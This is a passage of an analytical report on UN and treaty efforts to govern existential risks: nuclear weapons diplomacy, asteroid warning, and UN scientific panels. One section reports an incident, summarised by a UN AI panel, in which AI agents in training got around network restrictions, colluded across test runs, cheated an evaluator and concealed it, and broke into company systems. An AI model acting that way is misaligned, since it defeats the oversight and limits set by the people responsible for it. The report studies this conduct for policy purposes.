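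The last round of objections also concerned other subjects. At that stage a draft stood unless a delegation objected before a deadline, which diplomats call breaking silence. Global Policy UN Watch's *Summit of the Future* (2024) records that Pakistan broke silence on behalf of a group of 16 countries that included China, Russia, Egypt and Iran. The group reopened three paragraphs, which covered the responsibilities of rich and poor countries, debt, and development and climate finance. The emergency platform had already been dropped, probably because its supporters cared less about it than everyone cared about these issues.

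### Adoption without a vote

On 22 September, the day of the summit, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact stating that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a country's domestic jurisdiction. Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria supported it. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, asked the Assembly not to act on the amendment. The Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). It then adopted the Pact without a vote, as recorded in the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024).

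A small group of states could not change the Pact once most others were determined to keep it as it was. Supporters of the emergency platform might have tried to outvote its opponents, but they would probably have faced more than seven of them and risked losing the whole agreement over one clause.

Russia did not block the Pact but disassociated itself from the consensus, according to *Statement by Deputy Foreign Minister of the Russian Federation Sergey Vershinin*. Vershinin objected to faster nuclear disarmament and a stronger UN human rights office, among other things. He said the documents impose no obligations where governments had not reached consensus. He did not single out the sentence about existential risks.

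That sentence was agreed more easily than the platform. Leaders already said in the July draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) that they faced "a growing range of catastrophic and existential risks". The final version is slightly stronger because it adds that many of these risks come from human choices. Governments can easily accept such a sentence because it doesn't commit them to any action.

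The surviving text on global shocks, Action 54, has a little more content. It defines them as events that severely disrupt "a significant proportion of countries and the global population" and affect several sectors at once. Later negotiators can cite this definition, but it covers much less severe events than global catastrophic risk does. COVID-19, one of the models for the definition, killed 6–20 million people by Stauffer and colleagues' estimate, whereas the loss of a tenth of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths.

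Governments also left the Secretary-General's existing powers intact. In 2022 Guterres assembled a crisis group on food, energy and finance without any standing authority, and a successor could do the same. But governments haven't agreed on criteria for when to convene such a group, who should join it or when to disband it, so they would have to argue about these during the crisis. The platform was first proposed as a process but was reduced to a mention, since Action 54 sets no deadline, creates no body and doesn't require a report.

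### The Declaration on Future Generations

The Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact. It defines future generations as all those that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet, and it sets out principles, commitments and actions. Its advantage over UNESCO's 1997 text is that it comes from heads of state and government in the UN's main assembly. The Egmont Institute's *The UN Pact for the Future* counts the promise to consider future generations in decision-making among the Pact's innovative commitments, but judges that the agreement as a whole falls short of what Guterres wanted.

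Vershinin welcomed the declaration and called it "a shining example" of what consensus could achieve. His government had just rejected much of the rest, so its praise suggests that the declaration commits its signatories to very little. Governments can support the interests of people in 2200 and still disagree completely about nuclear weapons, emissions or debt today. They were also cautious about giving those people a representative. According to GNDR, a network of civil society groups working on disasters, they agreed only to explore the possibility of an envoy for future generations.

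The declaration has a section headed "Commitments", but it isn't legally binding. The Assembly will review it at a high-level meeting in its 2028–2029 session.

### Since September 2024

Implementation began in March 2025, when the Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, convened the first of three meetings, according to Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025). The meetings cover the entire Pact, from sustainable development to youth, and do not address existential risk separately. The clearest institutional result came from the other annex, the Global Digital Compact, in which governments called for the scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing the technology.

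Guterres's idea of a regular risk report also survived, largely because the UN's own staff could produce it. The UN published its first Global Risk Report in 2025. Its staff asked more than 1,100 people in 136 countries about 28 risks and how well prepared international institutions were for each. The survey helps show what worries people in government, business and research, but it is much less useful for judging whether a risk could end civilisation, because it records perceptions and respondents have no experience of such an event. A single report only draws attention to the risks, but reporting would become a continuing process if the UN kept publishing reports and governments met to discuss the results.

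Ponzio's main complaint is that most of the Pact's actions have no timeline or measure of progress. Heads of state and government are due to review the Pact in September 2028, and he wants them to begin negotiating changes to the UN Charter then. That seems very ambitious after governments refused even to let the Secretary-General draft rules for an emergency meeting. The next Secretary-General takes office in January 2027 and will have about twenty months before the review to decide how to interpret "consider approaches".

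## Nuclear weapons as a danger to all of humanity

Governments included one sentence on existential risks in the Pact for the Future and attached no duties to it. A large group of states went much further on nuclear weapons in 2017, when they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), a binding agreement based on an argument about human survival. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

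Most nuclear arms control starts from concern about the balance between rivals, not the danger to all of humanity. Negotiators aim for strategic stability, in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or race to build more weapons. Two governments can negotiate this between themselves, and other countries have no obvious claim to take part unless a nuclear war would ruin harvests everywhere.

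### The Baruch Plan

The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons from national armaments. That June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Under his plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. It could send inspectors anywhere, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

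Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic bombs, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own bomb project and admit inspectors while the United States still had a monopoly, while Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm with no way to check on anyone else.

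The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Baruch's demand about the veto made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, but Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945 and would probably have rejected any plan that stopped it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

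### Nuclear winter as a diplomatic argument

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published calculations of a nuclear winter caused by smoke from burning cities. Until then, a country far from any target could hope to escape a nuclear war. The calculations implied that its people might starve even if it had no part in the conflict.

Non-nuclear states soon raised nuclear winter at the United Nations. In December 1984 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the scientific findings, and later commissioned an expert study, published in 1988. In January 1985 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania met in Delhi and cited nuclear winter in a joint appeal to the nuclear powers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

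These efforts produced mentions and a short-lived process, but no commitment. The argument also depended on unsettled science. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published calculations that showed much milder cooling. Even mild cooling could cause famine, but extinction looked less likely. Governments that disliked the argument could wait for the researchers to agree. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said years later that the modelling had pushed him towards disarmament, but he also had strong economic reasons, so it's hard to know how much the science influenced him.

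### The humanitarian conferences

States returned to the argument in 2010 at a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has been in force since 1970. Under the NPT, five states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) may have nuclear weapons for now but must pursue disarmament under Article VI, and no other party may have them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The parties review the treaty about every five years and decide by consensus. In 2010 all of them, including the five, expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons".

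The nuclear powers could accept this phrase because it required nothing of them, but other governments then cited it for years as agreed language. The Global Priorities Project hoped that a UN text naming human extinction would be useful in the same way, and the 2010 phrase is a good precedent.

*The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW* (Kmentt, 2021) explains the strategy. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian disarmament diplomat, helped design the campaign, so he is well informed but far from neutral. The organisers wanted to move the discussion from the security of states that rely on nuclear weapons to the security of people everywhere. That would bring in doctors, relief workers and climate scientists, and make nuclear policy a concern for every government. Kmentt calls the weapons "an existential threat to the survival of all humankind" and thinks such a threat should not be left to a few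 states.

Norway hosted the first conference in Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013. According to the campaign group Reaching Critical Will's *Humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons*, 128 governments took part, and governments and relief agencies concluded that no adequate humanitarian response to a nuclear detonation would be possible. The question of humanitarian response was well chosen because officials could see that the destruction of a single city would overwhelm every hospital and aid agency in reach, whatever they believed about the end of civilisation.

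In February 2014 Mexico hosted a second meeting in Nayarit, on global and long-term effects. According to the ICRC's summary, the evidence across the conferences ranged from blast and fallout to mass displacement, and included environmental modelling of even small-scale nuclear use. Much of this concerned disasters from which humanity would recover. In his summary of the Nayarit meeting, the Mexican chair called for new international standards, including a legally binding instrument. A chair's summary doesn't need the participants' approval, so none of them could block it.

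Austria hosted the third conference in Vienna in December 2014. The United States and Britain both sent delegations, so Kmentt's statement that the nuclear-weapon states boycotted the humanitarian conferences is a little too strong, but neither country changed its policies. At the end, Austria pledged in its own name to seek ways to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". The pledge didn't specify a treaty, so governments with different ideas about the next step could support it, and 127 eventually did.

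By the 2015 NPT review, 159 states had joined a statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. The ICRC (2016) judged that political support for the idea had been more sustained than for any other recent initiative. The review ended without agreement because of a dispute over the Middle East.

### A forum that votes

The natural place to negotiate a nuclear treaty was the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus and had not produced a treaty since the 1990s. The supporters of a ban went to the General Assembly instead, which set up a working group open to all UN members. The nuclear-armed states stayed away. The ban's supporters then won a series of votes:

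| Date | Body and question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Working group: recommend negotiations | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| October 2016 | First Committee: hold negotiations in 2017 | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| December 2016 | General Assembly: confirm that decision | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| July 2017 | Negotiating conference: adopt the treaty | 122 | 1 | 1 |

Opposition fell from 35 votes to one because the opponents didn't attend the negotiations. The Netherlands attended under pressure from its parliament and cast the only vote against. Singapore abstained. In the First Committee, five nuclear-armed states had voted no, China, India and Pakistan had abstained, and North Korea had voted yes. None of these nine states took part in the negotiations.

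Kmentt gives a practical reason for choosing a ban. Non-nuclear states cannot dismantle other states' warheads or change their military doctrines, so a prohibition was "the one concrete action that non-nuclear-weapon states were able to effect themselves".

Parties to the treaty may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third Meeting*. They also may not host another country's weapons or help anyone else do these things, and they must assist people harmed by nuclear use or testing. Under the treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a nuclear-armed state may join before it has disarmed, as long as it removes and destroys its weapons by a deadline, which the parties set at ten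 years in 2022. The parties must also designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the irreversible end of the country's weapons programme. The negotiators left most verification details for later because no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks.

The treaty entered into force in January 2021. It had 75 parties when its first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, well below the 122 states that voted for it in 2017. Another 26 signatories and 46 observers attended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). Jiji Press's *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕* reported that all nine nuclear-armed states, Japan and the members of NATO stayed away. Germany and Norway, both in NATO, had sent observers in 2022, so American allies have become less engaged with the treaty.

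The parties have continued to base their case on human survival. In 2023 they declared that nuclear weapons "pose an existential threat to humanity as a whole". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, repeated those words to them in a March 2025 speech, reported in The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025). In 2026 the parties described deterrence itself as a mistaken idea that threatens everyone's survival.

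### The case for deterrence

On the day of the 2017 vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join the treaty. They argued that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. According to the argument for deterrence, a country that expects devastating retaliation will not start a major war, so abolishing nuclear weapons might bring back wars on the scale of 1939–45. On this view, the humanitarian evidence doesn't count against deterrence, because deterrence depends on nuclear war being horrific.

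Kmentt replies that deterrence can fail, through a deliberate decision, a miscalculation or an accident, and that bystanders would suffer if it did. Even a small annual risk accumulates over time. A hypothetical 1% chance of nuclear war each year would mean about a 63% chance of at least one war in a century. Seventy years without nuclear war is compatible with a 1% annual risk and with a much smaller one, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which is right.

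He also asks how nuclear-armed governments' plans account for deaths in countries outside the conflict. He writes that these governments acknowledge the humanitarian consequences in general terms and then change the subject to the defects of a ban. The complaint is fair because a government could believe that deterrence is worth the risk and still owe other countries an account of the risk it imposes on them.

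Opponents also argue that the world is too dangerous for disarmament. Kmentt answers that there will always be some real or perceived imbalance between states, and that many countries without nuclear weapons live in regions just as dangerous. He is right that the opponents' argument could justify waiting forever. But fear of Russia has been much stronger than the stigma the treaty was meant to create. Since 2022 Finland and Sweden have joined NATO, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty banning landmines, which Kmentt's generation of diplomats regarded as a success.

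Critics also object that a treaty without nuclear-armed members cannot eliminate a single warhead. Kmentt finds this circular, because the states that make the objection are the ones refusing to join. He adds that governments banned biological and chemical weapons before eliminating them. The comparison is weaker than he suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union helped negotiate the ban on biological weapons, and the United States had already renounced them. Both also took part in most of the talks on chemical weapons. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are closer precedents, because the largest military powers never joined them.

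Kmentt has a stronger answer to the charge that the ban undermines the NPT. No state has left the NPT because of the ban. Parties to the ban must keep any inspection agreements they already have with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and those without one must accept at least the minimum inspections required under the NPT. The last two NPT reviews broke down over Ukraine and Iran, not over the ban.

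Kmentt is less convincing when he answers critics who fear that campaigners will press Washington, London and Paris to disarm while Moscow and Beijing feel no such pressure. He responds that open debate is natural in a democracy, and that change on subjects such as climate and human rights also tends to start in democracies. That's true, but it doesn't address what happens if only one side gives up its weapons.

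### Stepping stones

Sweden voted for the ban in 2017 but decided in 2019 not to sign. That same year it brought together 16 states without nuclear weapons, including Germany, Japan, Kazakhstan and New Zealand, in a group that became the Stockholm Initiative. The group promotes "stepping stones", small steps that nuclear-armed states might accept and that are meant to build trust for larger ones. In February 2020 its ministers proposed 22 of these. They wanted the nuclear powers to disclose more about their arsenals, improve crisis hotlines and stop making material for bombs. They also wanted the United States and Russia to extend New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons.

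The approach avoids the main weakness of the ban because it asks each state only for steps that state could take. There has also been modest progress. Washington and Moscow extended New START in 2021, and the five nuclear powers issued their joint statement on avoiding nuclear war in January 2022. The Stockholm group probably deserves little credit for either, and the Biden administration had its own reasons for wanting the extension. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

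Nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states also have different aims when they speak of "risk reduction". Nuclear-armed states, as Kmentt describes them, want to avoid crises and misunderstandings so that deterrence works better. Non-nuclear states want the weapons to be less ready for use, for example by taking missiles off alert. A government that relies on visible readiness to deter an attack will accept a hotline much more readily than a slower launch procedure.

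Many states use both methods. Mexico, Chile, Nigeria and the Philippines belong to the prohibition treaty. They also joined Japan, Germany and other American allies in submitting the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) to the NPT review.

### The 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review

The review, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, gave the nuclear powers a chance to accept smaller steps. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft early, and it shrank from 13 pages to eight over four revisions. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments.

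The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or became weaker between the first draft and the last:

- no first use of nuclear weapons, and a successor to New START
- a halt to making material for bombs
- criticism of states that are expanding or modernising their arsenals
- binding promises not to attack non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons
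- human control over nuclear weapons

Several of these were close to the Stockholm group's stepping stones. The text instead gained more language on dialogue, transparency and crisis communication, which are forms of risk reduction that leave deterrence unchanged. The warning about catastrophic humanitarian consequences survived in a weaker form. So did a reference to the prohibition treaty, which suggests the nuclear powers could tolerate a mention of it.

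The majority did win one argument, over the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. The United States tried to delete support for the treaty, but so many states resisted that the final draft still urged the nuclear powers to ratify it. A large group that cares enough can also use the consensus rule to keep a paragraph in the text.

The most damaging dispute at the end was over the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States and Israel had first attacked Iran in June 2025 and had begun a second war against it in February. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet had already dropped paragraphs on North Korea and on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, apparently to satisfy Russia. He found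 no compromise on Iran and never put the draft forward for adoption.

The United States then proposed saving the paragraphs on how to run future reviews. The draft would have set up structured discussions of the nuclear powers' national reports, a very small step. Russia, China and Iran refused to separate these paragraphs from the rest, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The delegates agreed on little more than holding a preparatory meeting in 2028 and the next review in 2031.

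Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames regional disputes for the failure of the 2015, 2022 and 2026 reviews, which each deadlocked over a single regional dispute. He argues that reviews should not focus on such disputes. The successful review of 2010 supports him up to a point. Delegates kept the Middle East from blocking agreement that year by promising a conference on a regional zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The organisers postponed that conference in 2012, and disagreement over what to do next caused the 2015 review to fail.

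But removing the sentence on Iran would only have secured agreement on a draft that required very little of anyone. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) makes this point, and Chatham House puts part of the blame on the five powers' resistance to serious talk about disarmament. This seems the better diagnosis, because the nuclear powers' edits had left a text that would have changed little even if Iran had not prevented agreement.

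### Ambition and participation

Supporters of the ban went ahead without the nuclear-armed states and got almost everything they wanted on paper. The prohibition treaty counts as a commitment on this report's scale, but it mainly binds countries that had already promised under the NPT never to acquire nuclear weapons, and it covers none of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Delegates at the NPT review dropped most of their demands to keep the nuclear powers involved, and still failed to agree on a text. A less ambitious proposal therefore makes agreement possible but not likely, especially when the states that must agree are at war or supporting opposite sides in one.

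The trade-off is much smaller on subjects that don't threaten the arsenals. In autumn 2025, the First Committee approved arrangements for a meeting on helping victims and cleaning up contaminated land by 170 votes to four, with five abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. At their December 2026 conference, the parties to the ban agreed on a UN-managed programme to match affected communities with donors, but postponed a trust fund.

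Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, also credited that conference with influencing the nuclear powers. She noted that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had expanded compensation for victims of its own tests. The timing is weak evidence at best, since veterans in both countries had campaigned for decades. If she is right, the treaty has begun to affect how nuclear-armed states treat the people they harmed, which is a much smaller concession than giving up a weapon.

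## Expert bodies that establish the facts for governments

The countries behind the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons cannot make anyone disarm, but in 2024 they asked the United Nations to study what a nuclear war would do to everyone else. The General Assembly created a scientific panel that year over the objections of France, Russia and Britain. Governments had already set up expert bodies on asteroids without dispute, and in 2025 they created another for AI.

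These bodies all work in roughly the same way. Governments agree on how to choose the experts and on a mandate that defines which questions they may answer. The members mostly serve as specialists, not national delegates, so they can agree on findings without waiting for instructions from their capitals. They report through the UN, and governments then decide whether and how to act. An expert body therefore counts as a process on the scale of results.

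Expert bodies help mainly by getting governments to agree on the facts, which leaves them less to argue about. The ICRC's expert meetings on battlefield lasers served this purpose without a UN mandate.

### Asteroids: a warning at 1%

In 2013 the UN's outer space committee endorsed recommendations for an international response to asteroids. Earlier that year, an exploding meteor had shattered windows and injured people around Chelyabinsk in Russia. The recommendations led to the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which tracks asteroids and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which advises on how to deflect one. The committee works by consensus, so any member could have blocked the plan.

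Observatories, space agencies and independent observers join IAWN by signing up to share their data, and governments don't pick them. IAWN (2025) counted 61 signatories from 28 countries. NASA coordinates the network, an astronomer from Moscow sat on its steering committee, and Chinese astronomers attended its February 2025 meeting. The advisory group is smaller, with 20 members, because it admits only space agencies and similar bodies that could contribute to a mission. Romana Kofler of the UN's space office describes both groups in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026).

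The two bodies agreed in advance on thresholds for acting, so nobody has to decide during a scare whether the danger is serious enough to mention. IAWN sends a warning when an asteroid more than about 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The advisory group begins to assess space missions when the asteroid is larger than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years. Governments never agreed on such a threshold for the emergency platform.

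IAWN first used the rule for asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile reported on 27 December 2024. The possible date of impact was 22 December 2032.

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Passes 1% | Three centres in the United States and Europe compare their calculations |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN sends its first notice, which the UN's space office circulates to all member states |
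| 31 January | Above 1% | The advisory group decides that it is too early to plan a mission |
| 4 February | Above 1% | IAWN settles when it will send further notices: above 10%, below 1%, or when the asteroid fades from view |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The probability peaks, with no new notice |
| 21 February | Below 1% | IAWN keeps observing to confirm the drop |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN sends its final notice |

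It is normal for the estimated probability of an impact to rise and then fall sharply, and this does not mean the astronomers made a mistake. Early observations left a wide band of possible positions for the asteroid in 2032. As astronomers narrow such a band, Earth takes up a larger share of what is left, so the probability rises until the band no longer includes Earth. The first notice, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), warned that the chance could reach a couple of tens of percent but would more likely fall below 1%, so governments had a fair idea of what to expect. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) ruled out any significant chance of an impact for the next century.

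The notices did not require governments to do anything, but they gave every country the same information, including those along the possible path of impact, which ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. Many of these countries could not have tracked the asteroid themselves.

The episode tested the warning system well but showed little about how states would handle an existential risk. Later observations put 2024 YR4 at about 60 metres across, enough to destroy a city. An asteroid more than a kilometre across would put civilisation at risk, and astronomers have already found over 96% of those, according to an estimate accompanying Kofler's chapter. Much of the reduction in existential risk from asteroids has come from this search, which relied more on telescopes than on diplomacy.

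### Nuclear war: a study that three nuclear powers opposed

The proposal for a nuclear panel came from the scientists who advise the parties to the prohibition treaty. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024), they recommended it in December 2023, and Ireland and New Zealand took it to the First Committee the following autumn. One of the advisers argued that an impartial study would matter most to countries that had never done their own and would be bystanders in a nuclear war.

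The First Committee approved the resolution on 1 November 2024 by 144 votes to three, with 30 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 136 to three, with 29 abstentions, as recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024). The yes vote was probably lower mainly because of the date, since 25 countries did not vote on Christmas Eve.

France, Russia and Britain voted no both times. China voted yes, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea abstained. The United States abstained in the committee and did not vote in December. Reaching Critical Will, which campaigned for the resolution, says that France and Britain reportedly pressed other NATO members to oppose it. None did. Germany, Italy, Canada and Norway were among those that voted yes, while Poland, Spain and Turkey abstained. Finland and Sweden, by then both in NATO, also abstained,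 although Finland had paid for a study of existential risk and Sweden had voted for the prohibition treaty in 2017.

Britain gave the fullest explanation. In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, Riley, the British ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, said that governments had known the facts since at least 1968, when they wrote them into the preamble of the NPT, and that a panel could not produce new evidence or bring disarmament closer. He also called the panel's objectives ill-defined and asked for voluntary contributions to cover its cost. France's ambassador, Camille Petit, said that the panel would add nothing to what people already knew, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*. Russia published no official explanation at the time of the committee vote.

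For existential risk, the most important question about nuclear war is how many people would starve in countries that nobody attacked. The answer depends on how much smoke rises, how long it stays up and what happens to harvests and trade. Scientists were still arguing about this when the UN published its last study in 1988. *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war* (Diaz-Maurin, 2024) cites a 2023 review by the US National Academies, which found that the Pentagon's models concentrate on immediate effects and military objectives and give only "a partial accounting" of the consequences. If the American military has gaps of that size in its knowledge, some foreign ministries probably do too.

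Concern about deterrence may also have contributed to the opposition. Diaz-Maurin quotes testimony that Christopher Yeaw, of a research centre sponsored by US Strategic Command, gave to a National Academies committee in 2023. Yeaw warned against giving Russia and China the impression that environmental worries had left the United States "self-deterred", which he thought would undermine deterrence. By this reasoning, a government that relies on nuclear threats could object to a study of nuclear winter even if it believed every likely finding, because it would not want to seem too impressed by the research. Yeaw was speaking about American policy, so his testimony doesn't prove that this is why Britain, France or Russia voted as they did.

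The Secretary-General appointed 21 members to the panel from government nominations and a public call. They serve in their personal capacity and cover seven fields, including nuclear physics, climate, agriculture and economics. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, their task is to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, locally and across the planet, in the days, weeks and decades after it. They may draw conclusions and identify gaps in the research, but their mandate doesn't include judging deterrence or estimating how likely a war is.

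In 2026 the panel used the NPT review to explain its work. Its chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, spoke at a side event on 28 April (Pugwash, *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”*, 2026). Two days later the panel consulted governments, experts and campaigners at UN headquarters, where participants asked for regular contact with outside scientists and a place for affected communities (Human Rights Now, *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*, 2026). It held another session in Geneva in September. Its report is due in 2027, at the General Assembly's eighty-second session, and governments can then endorse it, commission more work or ignore it.

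Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bombing and a deputy chair of the panel, has already made the sceptics' job easier. He told reporters that the panel hoped to show "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. His medical evidence is extremely valuable, but whether nuclear war would do that is one of the questions the panel has to investigate. A finding of mass famine without extinction would still be a strong argument for the ban, and nuclear-armed governments would find that finding harder to dismiss if no member had announced a conclusion in advance.

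### AI: agreement on a panel, then a vote on its members

An advisory body appointed by Guterres recommended a scientific panel on AI, and governments then called for one in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The General Assembly set up the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss policy with the panel's findings available to them. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. The UN's record of the meeting shows that, among the panel's supporters, the European Union stressed scientific independence, while the G77 wanted help for developing countries to build their own expertise.

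Opposition appeared over the choice of members. Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to two. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday.

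The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition this century. The panel cannot regulate anything, though a government might reasonably fear that a scientific report will be the first step towards rules. Ukraine objected only to the expert nominated by Russia, because of his reported links to a state-owned bank. Britain supported the list but urged the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, the UN reported.

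The AI panel's mandate covers non-military AI and includes annual reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. The panel can also publish shorter briefs on urgent issues. No UN body reviews or approves its findings, whereas governments approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports line by line. That process is slow and tends to soften the wording, but governments can't easily disown a text they have approved. The AI panel can write faster and more bluntly, but no government has agreed to its findings.

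The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its members wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. They also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may have to decide before good evidence exists because by the time it arrives it could be too late. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegates had less than a week to read the report and get instructions from home, so the meeting was better suited to introducing the findings than to negotiating over them.

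### The September 2026 brief

On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, on an incident at OpenAI. The company had been training and testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on cybersecurity problems. Between May and July the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period examined, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

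Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the OpenAI incident. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) offers two interpretations of the incident. The more reassuring one is that the company neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it.

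These readings have very different consequences for diplomats. If the problem was poor security, governments could largely address it by requiring companies to improve their security, but if training itself produces agents that plan around safeguards, better barriers may work only until the next generation of models. The panel thought both readings were partly true and cited wider research on misaligned agents in support of the second. The incident is strong evidence that such behaviour can cause damage outside a laboratory, but weaker evidence of how often this will happen, because these agents were working on hacking problems and people eventually stopped them. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

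*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments, but makes no recommendations. Its best argument for international action is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The panel itself had to rely on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

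The panel had given states nothing to accept or reject, so they answered in their own speeches and declarations. On the same day, Finland and Norway launched a call by 22 countries for human control of AI. The brief can't have caused the call, because its text must have been ready beforehand, but the incident may have helped to attract support. According to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls that week, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such controls.

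Guterres went further than the panel could. WAM (2026) reported that he asked governments to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Convening states at a set threshold resembles the asteroid rule, because governments would agree on the trigger before they needed it. Governments haven't agreed to any such institution or threshold.

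Governments will discuss the findings at the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, eight months after the brief. The panel's preliminary report estimated that the complexity of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. At that pace, it will double at least once between the brief and the Dialogue.

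### Why asteroids were easier

Four conditions made planetary defence easy to accept, and the other two subjects lack most of them.

| Condition | Asteroids | Nuclear war | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | Met | Not met: the danger comes from rivals' plans against each other | Not met: companies and countries compete to build it |
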